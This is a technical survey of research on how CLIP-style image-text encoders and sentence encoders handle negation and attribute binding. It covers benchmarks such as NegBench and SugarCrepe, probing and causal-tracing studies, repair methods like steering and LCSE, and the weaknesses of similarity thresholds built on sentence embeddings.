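Hsieh and colleagues also tested how much of NegCLIP's improvement was real by comparing it with a control, CLIP trained further on COCO captions without hard negatives. On swapped captions made by the older rule-based methods, NegCLIP scored 94.4% and the control 68.8%. On SugarCrepe's swaps, NegCLIP scored 75.3% and the control 70.8%. So hard negatives did improve binding, but by about 5 points rather than the roughly 26 measured with the older kind of test.

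### How NegBench tests negation

SugarCrepe leaves out negation because a false caption made by adding "no" or "not" is too easy to spot. An older benchmark, CREPE, used such captions, for example "A teddy bear next to a stuffed fish. There is no teddy bear." When Hsieh and colleagues trained CLIP further on captions of this type, it scored 99.5% on test items of the same type, but its SugarCrepe scores hardly differed from the control's. The model had probably learned to reject any caption containing a negating word.

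NegBench avoids this shortcut by including negated captions that are true. *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues, 2025) describes the benchmark, which has about 79,000 items drawn from COCO, the smaller photograph collection VOC2007, video clips, chest X-rays and synthetic images.

For each image, the team listed some objects that it shows and some plausible ones that it lacks. In COCO and VOC2007, they used the existing labels to find missing objects that often appear alongside those shown. For images without such labels, a language model proposed missing objects and an object detector checked that they were absent. The team then wrote captions from templates and had the language model Llama 3.1 paraphrase them, keeping both versions for most tasks.

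About half of the items use 10,000 synthetic images, in pairs that differ by one object, such as an armadillo with and without a cactus. The team made them with Stable Diffusion, using a negative prompt to keep the object out of one image in each pair, and also checked the results with an object detector.

In the retrieval task, a model searches a collection for the image that matches a caption containing a negation. One COCO caption describes people making pies beside a wall of pots and pans and adds that "noticeably, there's no fork". The task is scored by recall@5, the share of captions for which the right image is among the top five results. On COCO, adding negations to the captions lowered recall@5 by 6.8 percentage points for OpenAI's CLIP and by 7.6 and 7.7 points for two versions trained on public data.

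These drops are modest because the rest of the caption usually identifies the photograph, so a model that ignored the remark about the fork would still do well. Some of the loss may come from the caption's extra length rather than the negation, and the measure counts only the original photograph as correct even if another fits the caption. The synthetic images are a harder test because each closely resembles another. On them, recall@5 fell by 23.0 points for NegCLIP and by 18.0 for CoN-CLIP, which was trained specifically on negation.

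The multiple-choice task depends much more directly on negation. A model must pick the one true caption out of four, and the captions follow three patterns: "This image includes A", "This image does not include B" and "This image includes A but not B". In a comparison of five models of the same size, most scored near the 25% expected from guessing, and the best result was CLIP's 39% on COCO. An appendix to the paper lists 16% for the same model and photographs, with no explanation for the difference, but later teams also got about 39%.

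Alhamoud and colleagues tested versions of CLIP whose image networks have 86 million, 307 million and 632 million parameters, and found no improvement with size. The newer SigLIP and AIMV2 did no better than the original CLIP.

The team also tested two medical encoders on chest X-rays. In the control task, a model chooses between two findings, such as "This image shows Lung Opacity" and "This image shows Atelectasis". In the negation task, it chooses between "This image shows Lung Opacity" and "This image does not show Lung Opacity". Accuracy was lower on the negation task, by 15.8 points for BioMedCLIP and 33.2 points for CONCH. CONCH was a slightly odd choice, since its developers built it for pathology, where the images are of tissue samples. But BioMedCLIP has broader biomedical training, and it was also much less accurate on the negation task.

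### Affirmation bias in one question

One COCO photograph in NegBench shows a person and no fork. A model has to choose among these captions:

- A: "A person is present in this image, but there's no fork."
- B: "This image shows a fork, with no person in sight."
- C: "A fork is shown in this image."
- D: "No person is present in this image."

The correct answer is A. Suppose an encoder ignores "no" and records only which objects a caption mentions. Let the first coordinate stand for "person" and the second for "fork". The photograph is then (1, 0), captions A and B are both (1, 1), C is (0, 1) and D is (1, 0). The cosine with the photograph is 0.71 for A and B, 0 for C and 1 for D. The encoder therefore picks D, which denies that there is a person in the photograph.

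This is affirmation bias, although it can look like a preference for negation. Alhamoud and colleagues found that most CLIP models chose negated captions too often. They did so because a caption like D mentions only something visible, whereas A also mentions a fork that isn't there.

Affirmation bias also explains scores far below chance. For a VOC2007 photograph of a motorbike without a person, the correct caption is "There is no person in this image", and one of the wrong ones is "This image does not feature a motorbike". An encoder that ignores negation gives the wrong caption a higher score because it mentions the object in the photograph. On VOC2007 questions, where guessing would get 25% right, CLIP got only 3% right when the correct caption was purely negative and 82% when it was affirmative.

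The 82% suggests that CLIP doesn't ignore negation completely. An encoder that did would give "this image includes a dog" and "this image does not include a dog" the same score, so it would do no better than chance at choosing between them. CLIP seems to score the affirmative wording somewhat higher, but not by enough to outweigh a mismatch in the objects. Some correct captions also mention a second visible object, which would raise their scores for a reason unrelated to negation.

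### Negation in the training captions

Park and colleagues counted negating words in LAION-400M, a public collection of image-caption pairs used to train open versions of CLIP. Of its 414 million captions, 2.91 million (0.70%) contain a negating word, and these words make up 0.08% of all words. If OpenAI's unpublished training data were similar, a batch of 32,768 captions would include about 230 with a negation, and many of those negations would be unrelated to the picture.

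Alhamoud and colleagues tested whether more negation in the training data would help. They started with CC12M, a collection of about 10 million captioned images. Llama 3.1 listed objects that each caption mentioned and others that would fit the scene but were missing, and a detector checked both lists against the image. Llama 3.1 then wrote three new captions per image that mention something absent, about 30 million in total. Another set, of about 40 million captions, pairs each image with one true caption and three false ones, like the multiple-choice task.

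The team trained CLIP further on the original captions, on the negated captions, and on the negated captions together with the multiple-choice set. These are the results on COCO:

| Further training | Recall@5, ordinary captions | Recall@5, negated captions | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8% | 48.0% | 39.2% |
| Original CC12M captions | 58.8% | 54.5% | 34.7% |
| Negated captions | 58.5% | 57.8% | 47.3% |
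| Negated captions and multiple-choice set | 54.2% | 51.9% | 54.4% |

The abstract reports a 10% increase in recall on negated queries, but most of that gain came from training on the original captions, which raised recall by 6.5 points. Adding negated captions raised it by only 3.3 more, but narrowed the gap between negated and ordinary queries from 6.8 points to 0.7.

The multiple-choice results are stronger evidence that the training captions matter. With the same images, the model scored 12.6 points higher after training on negated captions than after training on the original ones. Adding the multiple-choice set to the training data raised the score another 7 points but lowered recall on both kinds of query. Part of that gain may come from familiarity with the format, because the training set and the test both have four options and were written with help from the same language model.

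### Encoders tested in 2026

*HANCLIP* (Le, Durrant and colleagues, 2026) reports NegBench scores for several encoders, split by the kind of caption that is correct. LongCLIP and SmartCLIP are newer versions of CLIP that accept longer texts. HANCLIP, the team's own method, trains an existing encoder on 20,000 examples to move false captions away from true ones.

| Encoder | Affirmative | Negated | Mixed | All |
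|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (ViT-B/32) | 69.2% | 6.9% | 39.5% | 39.4% |
| NegCLIP | 47.2% | 14.8% | 16.4% | 26.5% |
| LongCLIP (ViT-L/14) | 64.7% | 11.4% | 33.7% | 37.3% |
| SmartCLIP (ViT-L/14) | 61.3% | 13.3% | 32.3% | 36.2% |
| CLIP with HANCLIP training | 62.4% | 10.9% | 43.4% | 39.6% |
| CLIP trained on NegBench's CC12M data | 73.0% | 34.1% | 56.4% | 55.0% |
| The same, with HANCLIP training added | 81.5% | 31.3% | 60.6% | 58.5% |

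Encoders have made little progress on purely negated captions, though this is not visible in their overall scores. The best encoder in the comparison got 34.1% of these captions right, only 9 points better than guessing, even after training on tens of millions of captions written to teach negation. Adding HANCLIP training to that encoder raised its overall score but made it slightly worse on negated captions. *SpaceVLM* did much better on such captions by using a language model to handle the negation.

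Le and colleagues suggest that mixed captions are easier to learn because they name something visible as well as something absent. Another reason may be their training examples, which add negation to true captions with phrases that leave the meaning unchanged, such as "It is not false that" and "There is no doubt that". Learning to ignore negation from these examples would not help an encoder with a caption like "There is no person in this image".

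*Omni-NegCLIP* (Xu, 2026) compares encoders on two benchmarks where chance is 50%, and shows how much the choice of test matters. In CC-Neg, a model chooses between a true caption and a copy that negates one of the objects in the picture, so the caption with the negation is always false. In NegRefCOCOg, which Park and colleagues built, a model chooses which of two crops of similar objects matches a negated description. The description is always true of one crop, so spotting the word "not" doesn't help the model choose.

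CoN-CLIP scored 99.7% on CC-Neg, up from 65.7% for the original CLIP, but its 55.2% on NegRefCOCOg was below CLIP's 57.7%. Park and colleagues' retrained encoder, NegationCLIP, improved on CLIP mainly on NegRefCOCOg, where it scored 63.9%, and reached only 66.2% on CC-Neg. Xu trained a model on both kinds of example, and it scored 99.6% on CC-Neg and 64.6% on NegRefCOCOg.

A program that always chose the caption without a negating word would score 100% on CC-Neg, so the scores above 99% don't prove a strong understanding of one type of negation, although Xu treats them as proof. NegRefCOCOg is the better test, and all the retrained encoders that Xu compared scored below 66% on it.

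### Why a low score does not locate the fault

These benchmarks measure how well an image embedding matches a text embedding, and several faults can produce the same wrong match. When CLIP matches a photograph of a person to "No person is present in this image", its text encoder may have lost the "no", or the text embedding may encode the "no" in coordinates that are close to zero in every image embedding and so barely affect the cosine similarity. If a caption is about a missing fork, the image encoder may also have failed to encode whether there is a fork.

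Alhamoud and colleagues also tested LLaVA, a chatbot that combines CLIP's image encoder with a language model. It did much better than the CLIP models on the multiple-choice questions, so the image encoder is unlikely to be the main problem. The comparison is not quite even, because LLaVA reads all four captions together and can compare them, while CLIP encodes each one separately.

The scores apply most directly to software that performs the same task as the tests, such as a filter that compares images with a written description. A safety inspector who searches a photo archive for "construction sites with no barriers", an example from the NegBench paper, would probably get many pictures of barriers.

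The scores are less informative about image generators, which mostly use token embeddings, and about filters that compare one text with another. An encoder whose text and image embeddings are poorly aligned could fail NegBench but still separate "a gun" from "no gun" in a prompt filter. An encoder could also pass NegBench but give those two prompts a cosine similarity above the filter's threshold.

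## What probes show about where the information is lost

Benchmarks don't show whether an encoder has lost the information that distinguishes two descriptions or whether the similarity score doesn't reflect it. Developers can fix a scoring problem without replacing the encoder, but if the information is lost, only a different encoder will help.

Researchers look for this information with probes, small models trained to recover a fact from embeddings without changing the encoder. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the coordinates for each possible answer and picks the answer with the highest sum. If a probe succeeds on new examples, the fact must be in the embedding, but cosine similarity may not depend on it, as in the two-coordinate dog example. If a probe fails, the fact may still be there, because another probe might recover it.

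### Rebuilding captions from one vector

The older argument that the text encoder loses the information comes from Kamath, Hessel and Chang (2023), *Text encoders bottleneck compositionality in contrastive vision-language models*. They assembled 18,100 short captions, ranging from "a cat" to "a cat chasing a dog". Many were odd combinations, such as "a crab lifting a rhino", that a model couldn't guess. They encoded each caption as a single pooled embedding and trained T5, a language model, to reconstruct the caption from it. A reconstruction counted as correct only if every word matched.

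| Encoder | Captions rebuilt exactly |
|---|---|
| CLIP (ViT-B/32) | 13.2% |
| CLIP (ViT-L/14, larger) | 28.5% |
| NegCLIP | 28.6% |
| CLIP with a text encoder first trained on text alone | 28.9% |
| Sentence encoder | 41.6% |
| Encoder trained for this task | 92.9% |

The last row shows that one vector can hold almost everything in these captions. The averages exclude captions with negation or counting, which were even harder. For captions like "a cat that is not yawning", T5 succeeded 6.8% of the time with the smaller CLIP and 58.4% with the encoder first trained on text alone. This is probably because negation is much more common in ordinary text than in image captions.

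However, exact matching makes the loss look larger than it is. With the smaller CLIP, T5 rebuilt only 3.0% of captions as simple as "a cat", compared with 38.2% of captions like "an orange cat". CLIP is good at recognising objects, so its embedding of "a cat" almost certainly represents a cat. T5 tended to add details, such as turning "a tarantula" into "a tarantula in a hand", which exact matching counts as an error. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that they used only one kind of probe and that a linear one might reveal more.

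Kamath and colleagues also tested CLIP on 600 pairs of photographs with captions that differ by one word. When T5 could not rebuild one of the two captions, the larger CLIP failed to match the captions to the right photographs 96% of the time. When T5 rebuilt both, CLIP still failed 59% of the time. They conclude that correct matching requires a recoverable caption, but that this is not sufficient. The 59% failure rate means that many errors arise after the text is encoded, or in the image encoder.

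### Colours that a probe can recover and CLIP's score cannot

Linear probes give very different results for attribute binding. In *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh used computer-generated scenes with two objects, such as a blue cylinder and a red cube. CLIP chose the correct caption over one with the colours swapped 56%, 51% and 50% of the time on three sets of scenes, compared with 50% for guessing.

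The team then trained a separate linear probe for each kind of object to name its colour from a single embedding. On new scenes, the probes were right 99% to 100% of the time with text embeddings and 95% to 99% with image embeddings. Text probes stayed above 80% with up to ten objects in a scene, while image probes fell from about 90% to about 60%. Another probe had to detect one red sphere among green spheres and red cubes, which a list of the colours and shapes present would not reveal. It was right more than 80% of the time with up to 35 objects.

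The team's control experiment complicates this result. The team trained encoders intended to be bags of words, starting from random weights and teaching them to list the colours in a scene without linking them to objects. Probes still identified the right colour 85% of the time from the text encoder and 66% from the image encoder. The team interprets the drop from CLIP's scores as confirmation that a bag-of-words encoder lacks binding.

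But a probe on a true bag of words would score only about 56%, because it would be right in the one scene out of eight where the two colours are the same and would have to guess between them in the rest. The control text encoder did better than that, so it kept a good deal of binding information that its training did not reward, presumably because the network processes words in order. CLIP's near-perfect score still shows that its text embeddings contain the information, but it is weaker evidence that CLIP's training taught the encoder to bind.

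To make the score use this information, Koishigarina and colleagues inserted a matrix $A$ between the text embedding $T$ and the image embedding $I$:

$$s=I^{\top}A\,T$$

The matrix $A$ starts as the identity, which gives CLIP's ordinary score, and is trained with swapped captions as hard negatives. For the larger CLIP, training adjusts about 590,000 numbers and leaves the model's 428 million weights unchanged. Accuracy on new scenes rose from 50–58% to 94–97%. A matrix can't restore information that an embedding lacks, so the gain must come from information already in the embeddings.

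The probe weights suggest why CLIP's own score fails to capture which colour belongs to which object. Both encoders record this information, but in different directions, and CLIP's training did little to align them. The cosine between the text and image probe weights was only 0.09 to 0.20 before the change and 0.65 to 0.78 after it.

The gain is smaller on natural photographs. On SugarCrepe's swapped captions, the matrix raised accuracy from 62% to 74%, close to NegCLIP's 75%. A matrix trained without swapped captions reached 69%, so training on them accounts for about 5 points, much as it did for NegCLIP. The matrix also made CLIP slightly worse at classifying pictures of single objects.

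Later work by the same team (Uselis and colleagues) helps explain both the success and its limits. They took the embedding of a two-object scene, subtracted the average vector for one object and added the vector for another. Probes then gave the right answer for the edited scene 94% to 99% of the time. This suggests that the embedding is roughly a sum of object vectors, so a linear probe can succeed by detecting the "red cube" vector in that sum.

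However, the team could not fit CLIP's object vectors with a simple formula, which suggests that the encoder handles each combination separately. The probes and the matrix were trained on scenes containing the same coloured objects in other pairings, so their success is little evidence about combinations that never appeared in training.

### The word "no" inside CLIP's text encoder

The evidence that the information survives is weaker for negation. In *How and where does CLIP process negation?*, Quantmeyer, Mosteiro and Gatt (2024) traced how the encoder processes the word "no". They used pairs of sentences such as "There are giraffes" and "There are no giraffes". CLIP chooses the correct sentence for 68.6% of photographs.

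Their method, called causal tracing, works as follows:

1. Run the negated sentence through the encoder and save the vector at every layer and word position.
2. Run the plain sentence, but at one layer and position put in the saved vector from the negated sentence.
3. Measure how much of the original difference between the two sentences' scores this one replacement restores.
4. Repeat for every layer and position.

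In the cases that CLIP got clearly right, replacements in the earliest layers had an effect mainly at the word "no". The effect moved to the last two positions in layer 4, and from layer 8 it was concentrated at the end marker. The end marker's vector becomes the pooled embedding, so "no" does influence the final vector.

Quantmeyer and colleagues also looked at attention heads, the parts of a layer that control how much information each token takes in from the others. About 8% of the heads gave clearly more weight to "no" than to "some" in the same position. But they did this just as much when CLIP chose the wrong sentence as when it chose the right one, which suggests that an encoder can detect the word without using it correctly.

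Sammani and colleagues tested how clearly the encoder marks a caption as negated. They had a language model negate 4,000 COCO captions in varied wording, then trained a linear probe at each layer to separate the originals from the negated versions. The layer 4 probe was at least 99% accurate in three versions of CLIP. Probes at the late layers, which are closest to the pooled embedding, were less accurate.

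This shows less than the colour probes do, because the classifier never has to identify what the negation applies to. Even a bag-of-words encoder could pass by recording that the caption contains "no" or "without".

### Steering towards negation

The probe's weights define a direction, and Sammani and colleagues used it to change the encoder's output. When a query contains a negation, they adjust the vector $h$ at the end marker in every layer:

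$$h\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,h+\alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\,w$$

Here $w$ is the probe's direction scaled to length 1, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. The best $\alpha$ found was 0.13, and larger values distorted the rest of the meaning.

They tested the method with 900 short queries, such as "a supermarket scene with a shopping cart but no cashier", on a collection of 25,000 photographs. They used a language model that also handles images to check whether the top result showed the right scene without the excluded object. Steering raised the success rate from 44.9% to 54.3%, compared with 53.1% for the version of CLIP that Alhamoud and colleagues had retrained on negated captions. When a smaller model did the checking, the retrained CLIP was slightly ahead, at 55.9% to 53.7%. The two methods are therefore about equal, although steering needs only 4,000 captions and no images.

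It is unclear why steering works. The method adds the same $w$ whatever the query excludes, so $w$ alone cannot indicate that "a kitchen with no fridge" excludes fridges. Later layers may combine $w$ with the rest of the caption. Sammani and colleagues do not report a control with a random direction of the same strength, so part of the gain could have another cause.

Another test used uncommon scenes, such as a giraffe that is not outdoors. Steering got the top result right for 80% of queries, the original CLIP for 60%, and two retrained versions for 50% each. The test had only ten queries, so the drop from 60% to 50% is a single query.

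Sammani and colleagues used a judge because recall counts only one photograph as correct for each query and doesn't show whether a model handles the negation or is just better at finding the right scene.

On NegBench, NegCLIP's top result satisfied the whole query 53.1% of the time, compared with 40.3% for CLIP. But among top results with the right scene, the excluded object was absent in 86% of NegCLIP's and 85% of CLIP's, so nearly all of NegCLIP's advantage came from finding the right scene more often.

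CoN-CLIP, which Sammani and colleagues call ConCLIP, is an extreme example of a model that scores well on a benchmark despite mishandling negation. Its success rate on the 900 short queries was 30.7%, well below the original CLIP's, and it got none of the uncommon scenes right. For negated queries it often returned unrelated pictures, such as toilets when the query was for a kitchen without a fridge. Alhamoud and colleagues had already found that CoN-CLIP gives all negated captions almost the same embedding, whatever they negate. This hardly lowers its score on CC-Neg, where the negated caption is always the wrong one.

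### Splitting a query into its concepts and a remainder

*Similarity Is Not Logic* (Alshehri, Yang and colleagues, 2026) separates missing information from ignored information more directly. It first compares CLIP's rankings of COCO photographs for "a X" and "no X", where X is a kind of object. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.94, where 1 means the same order. Changing "and" to "or" in a two-object query also gave a correlation of 0.94, about the same as trivial rewording (0.95).

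To find out why, they split the embedding $t$ of a query about concepts A and B into two parts. If $t_A$ and $t_B$ are the embeddings of "a A" and "a B", then

$$t=\underbrace{a\,t_A+b\,t_B}_{\text{span}}+t_\perp$$

The span is the closest that any weighted sum of $t_A$ and $t_B$ can come to $t$. The remainder $t_\perp$ is perpendicular to both. The score of an image with embedding $v$ splits in the same way:

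$$v\cdot t=a\,(v\cdot t_A)+b\,(v\cdot t_B)+v\cdot t_\perp$$

In CLIP the weights $a$ and $b$ are nearly equal for most queries with two concepts, so the span acts like an average of the scores for A and B. Any effect of "not", "or" or "neither" beyond such a weighted average has to come from the remainder. Alshehri and colleagues measure the remainder in two ways. Its gain is its share of the variation in scores across images:

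$$G=\frac{\operatorname{Var}(v\cdot t_\perp)}{\operatorname{Var}(v\cdot t_{\text{span}})+\operatorname{Var}(v\cdot t_\perp)}$$

The remainder's alignment is how well it ranks images on its own. This is measured by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct image outscores a randomly chosen incorrect one, so 50% is chance. A remainder with low gain and good alignment holds useful information that has little effect on the score.

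Suppose that for the query "not a dog", a photograph with a dog scores 0.243 from the span and 0.010 from the remainder, while one without a dog scores 0.180 and 0.030. The remainder is higher for the correct photograph, but the totals are 0.253 and 0.210, so the photograph with a dog ranks first. If the remainder counted four times as much, the totals would be 0.283 and 0.300, and the correct photograph would rank first.

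Alshehri and colleagues tried this amplification on CLIP. For "not A", the full score had an AUC of about 12%, while the remainder alone had an AUC of 68%. Amplifying the remainder raised the full score's AUC to about 66%, so some information about negation is present but outweighed.

The signal is weak, though. About one random direction in five would rank the images as well as the remainder does. The signal also depends on the wording. In a further test, the remainder had an AUC of 65% for "not a X", 59% for "without a X" and 53% for "no X". "Present but ignored" fairly describes how CLIP handles "not a dog", but for "no dog" the remainder holds almost nothing that would help rank images.

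Remainders for different objects point in similar directions, with an average cosine of 0.65. But using one object's remainder to rank images for another lowered the AUC from 65% to 51%. The part that helps with ranking is therefore specific to the object, which makes it more surprising that Sammani and colleagues improved results with one direction for all queries.

"Neither A nor B" fails in a different way. Its remainder alone has an AUC of 17%, far below chance, so amplifying it can't help. The remainder's average score is 0.063 for images that contain both objects and 0.004 for images that contain neither. Alshehri and colleagues conclude that it reflects how prominent the two objects are in an image, not that they should be absent. "Not A and not B" gave almost the same result, so the grammar is not the cause.

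### Why retrained encoders still fail the "no X" test

Retraining the encoder seems the obvious remedy if it holds so little usable information about "no X". To make NegationCLIP, Park and colleagues kept the image encoder fixed and retrained the text encoder on 229,000 image-caption pairs. Some captions mention a plausible object that a second model had confirmed was absent. Others turn a question that people had answered "no" into a negated statement, so that the captions negate actions and attributes as well as objects. On sentences like the giraffe pair, accuracy rose from 71% to 80%, while CoN-CLIP reached 72%.

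Alshehri and colleagues tested CLIP and several retrained versions on single negations in two ways. In the caption test, the model must match one image to one of two captions, such as "bicycle" and "no bicycle", and the negated caption is the correct answer for about half the images. In the ranking test, the query is "no X", and images without X should score higher than images with X.

| Encoder | Caption test (chance 50%) | NegBench, COCO (chance 25%) | AUC for "no X" (chance 50%) |
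|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 58.0% | 39.3% | 11.2% |
| NegCLIP | 66.0% | 28.7% | 9.3% |
| CoN-CLIP | 67.7% | 25.7% | 17.2% |
| CLIP trained on NegBench's CC12M data | 73.7% | 54.5% | 12.7% |
| NegCLIP trained on the same data | 77.3% | 56.2% | 10.9% |
| NegationCLIP | 76.3% | 31.0% | 19.0% |

All the retrained encoders improved on the caption test, and all of them still rank images with X far above images without it. This is possible because the caption test compares two texts for the same image, while the ranking test compares images for the same text. The following invented scores show how a model can pass one and fail the other:

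| Text | Photo with a dog | Photo without a dog |
|---|---|---|
| "a dog" | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| "no dog", before retraining | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| "no dog", after retraining | 0.25 | 0.22 |

Before retraining, "a dog" is the higher-scoring caption for both photographs. Afterwards, the model picks the right caption for each in the caption test. But for the query "no dog", the photograph with the dog still scores higher, though by a smaller margin than before.

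Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Know-Thy-Not*, offer a reason why training tends to stop there. Take the query "a cat without a dog" and two photographs that are alike except that one also shows a dog. Let $\alpha$ be the strength of the dog direction in that photograph's embedding and $\beta$ its strength in the query's. Then

$$s(\text{cat only})-s(\text{cat and dog})=-\alpha\beta$$

Since $\alpha$ is positive, the photograph without the dog ranks first only if $\beta$ is negative. But the part of training that moves a caption's embedding closer to that of its own image doesn't make $\beta$ negative. Images that fit the caption contain no dog, so a nonzero $\beta$ does nothing to improve the match. Because the query has a fixed length, any weight on dogs also leaves less for cats, so the best value of $\beta$ is zero and the encoder learns to ignore dogs rather than penalise them.

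The abstract's stronger claim, that the failure is inherent in using a single embedding, doesn't follow. CLIP's full loss also pushes each caption away from the other images in the batch, and any that show dogs push $\beta$ below zero. This push is small when the batch contains few dogs, which may be why it has little effect in practice. Kim and colleagues argue that hard negatives mostly teach a general response to negating words, which fits the collapse of CoN-CLIP.

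Retraining can help with ranking, however. Kim and colleagues built a test in which every collection includes images that contain both the wanted and the excluded object. They scored it by mean average precision, which is higher when correct images come earlier. CLIP scored 63.2 and the retrained NegationCLIP scored 72.9. Removing the excluded object's direction from the query, with no training, gave 73.2. Subtracting a separate penalty when the excluded object appears in the image gave 82.8.

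### Applying the logic outside the encoder

The simplest external method easily passes the "no X" test, with an AUC of 88.7% using the original CLIP. It scores each image for "X", converts the score to a number $p$ between 0 and 1, and ranks the images by $1-p$. This reverses the ranking for "X", so the AUC measures how well CLIP recognises objects, and CLIP doesn't have to process the word "no".

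Alshehri and colleagues extend this to longer queries in a method called LCSE:

1. A language model extracts the concepts from the query, marks which ones should be absent and identifies the connecting word.
2. CLIP scores the image for each concept separately, and a fixed formula converts each score to a value $p$ between 0 and 1.
3. For a concept that should be absent, the method replaces $p$ with $1-p$.
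4. It combines the values, with low values counting most for "and" and high values for "or".
5. It compares the result with a plain average of the original $p$ values and adjusts CLIP's ordinary score for the whole query by the difference.

The last step preserves what the ordinary score records about setting and style. For a query with one negated concept, the formula reduces to

$$s_{\text{new}}=s_{\text{no X}}-2\,(s_X-0.22)$$

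where 0.22 is the score at which CLIP is about as likely to be looking at an X as not. With the scores in the invented example after retraining, the photograph with the dog drops from 0.25 to 0.13 and the one without rises from 0.22 to 0.26. Subtracting twice the score for "X" ranks images in the same way as using the single vector $t_{\text{no X}}-2t_X$. So a single text vector can penalise an object, contrary to what Kim and colleagues claim.

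On the team's benchmark of five kinds of logical query, LCSE raised CLIP's accuracy from 58.3% to 85.5%, compared with 73.2% for NegationCLIP, the best retrained encoder. On "neither A nor B" queries, LCSE raised accuracy from 54.4% to 82.4%. For these results, LCSE was given the correct breakdown of each query, but when a language model produced the breakdown, overall accuracy was still 85.2%. Ordinary image search worked almost as well as before.

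The repairs differ mainly in how they determine what a negation applies to. Retraining leaves this to the encoder, which has learned little about it, as the "no X" test shows. Steering adds the same direction for every negated query. The linear map lets the similarity score use binding information already in the embeddings, but Koishigarina and colleagues did not test it on negation. LCSE, the image penalty and *SpaceVLM* use a separate language tool to identify what is negated before CLIP scores anything.

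Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not Just What's There*, tried to do without such a tool. They trained a small network to extract the negated concept from the layers of an unchanged CLIP, then subtracted the image's similarity to that concept. The method scored 96.6% on CC-Neg but only 34.5% on NegBench's COCO questions. That is above the 25.7% they report for CoN-CLIP but below the roughly 39% that the original CLIP gets in most other comparisons. The extracted concept is evidently often wrong or incomplete outside the training data.

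External logic also depends on how well CLIP recognises the objects in a query. LCSE was right 90.4% of the time when CLIP detected every object reliably (an AUC above 90%) and 76.0% when it detected at least one poorly (below 75%). Alshehri and colleagues tested it only on whether objects are present or absent. A query such as "a red cube but no blue sphere" would also need a reliable score for "blue sphere". CLIP's ordinary score does not provide one in a scene with a blue cube and a red sphere.

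## Sentence encoders and the similarity thresholds built on them

Like CLIP, sentence encoders mishandle negation, and they can score a sentence as closer to its own negation than to a paraphrase. This happens even though they learn from ordinary prose, where negation is much more common than in image captions, and don't have to match text with images, which accounts for some of CLIP's errors. It is a serious problem for similarity gates, which decide only by whether the similarity score of two texts passes a fixed threshold.

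### Negations that outscore paraphrases

*Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) compares the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a negated version of it and with "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity". Human raters had scored the similarity of the original and this last sentence at 0.96 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Encoder | Cosine with the negation | Cosine with the paraphrase | Lead of the negation |
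|---|---|---|---|
| gte-base-en-v1.5 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.12 |
| gte-large-en-v1.5 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.09 |
| bge-base-en-v1.5 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.08 |
| bge-small-en-v1.5 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.06 |
| bge-large-en-v1.5 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.05 |
| mxbai-embed-large-v1 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.04 |
| e5-base-v2 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.03 |
| e5-large-v2 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.03 |
| multilingual-e5 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.00 |

Eight of the nine encoders scored the negation higher than the paraphrase, and the other scored them equally. But this example is worse than average. Cao ran the same comparison on a large set of sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity, using a rule-based tool to negate the first sentence of each pair. For pairs rated nearly equivalent (above 0.8), the negation scored higher than the second sentence only about 23% of the time. This rose to 52% for pairs rated between 0.6 and 0.8, and to 99% for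 unrelated pairs (below 0.2).

A negation therefore scores about as high as a rough paraphrase. The rating guidelines give 0.6 to sentences that are roughly equivalent but differ in some important information, so an encoder that scores a negation near 0.6 is arguably following them. That may be suitable for a search engine, but not for checking whether an instruction has been reversed.

Encoders differ more on SemAntoNeg, a benchmark that combines negation with antonyms. For a sentence like "the door is open", the correct paraphrase would be "the door is not closed", and the wrong options "the door is not open" and "the door is closed". Guessing gets 33% right. The older MPNet encoter got 31%, the eight newer encoders of ordinary size averaged 59%, and gte-Qwen2-7B, which is built on a language model with 7 billion parameters, got 82%. Size alone doesn't explain that score, since another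 encoder built on a 7-billion-parameter model got only 59%.

### Swapped roles and shuffled words

"The bank sued the customer" and "the customer sued the bank" contain the same words, so an encoder can only separate them by using word order. Li, Michail and colleagues (2025), in *Sentence Smith*, built a test of this kind in four steps:

1. A parser turns a sentence such as "The snake bites the tiger" into a graph that records who does what to whom.
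2. A rule edits the graph, for example by swapping the snake and the tiger or by negating the verb.
3. A generator turns the edited graph back into a sentence, here "The tiger bites the snake".
4. A model that detects contradictions discards any result that does not clearly contradict the original.

An encoder passes if it puts the original sentence closer to a true paraphrase, such as "A tiger is being bitten by a serpent", than to the edited sentence. Across 29 encoders, the edited sentence scored at least as high as the paraphrase in 21% of cases with swapped roles, 29% of those with negation and 31% of those with an antonym.

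The figure for swapped roles is hard to interpret because the rule swaps any two parts of the graph, not just the two participants in an event. One edit turned "Jean-Marc Wenger, who lives in Klingau" into "Jean-Marc Klonau a Wenger resident". An encoder could reject this edit because of the garbled names, even if it doesn't represent who did what.

*ALEE* (Michail, Psychias and colleagues, 2026) fixes this by swapping only the doer of an action and the person or thing affected. It also compares the English sentences with a translation rather than an English paraphrase. For example, the encoder must place a Romansh sentence closer to "The doctor believes the treatment works" than to "The doctor doesn't believe the treatment works". The test covers more than 275 languages, and guessing gets 50% right.

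Negation was the easiest of the four kinds of edit in all three of the team's datasets. Swapped roles were harder, about as hard as antonyms and words replaced by more general ones. Averaged over all four, LaBSE, an encoder trained to match translations, got 88% right, while the three Qwen3 encoders got between 69% and 80%. The largest Qwen3 encoder has 8 billion parameters, far more than LaBSE, so a gate's developer can't assume a bigger encoder will be better at this. Accuracy was about 15% lower on paragraphs where only one sentence had changed than on single sentences. A reversed clause in a long set of instructions would be even easier to miss.

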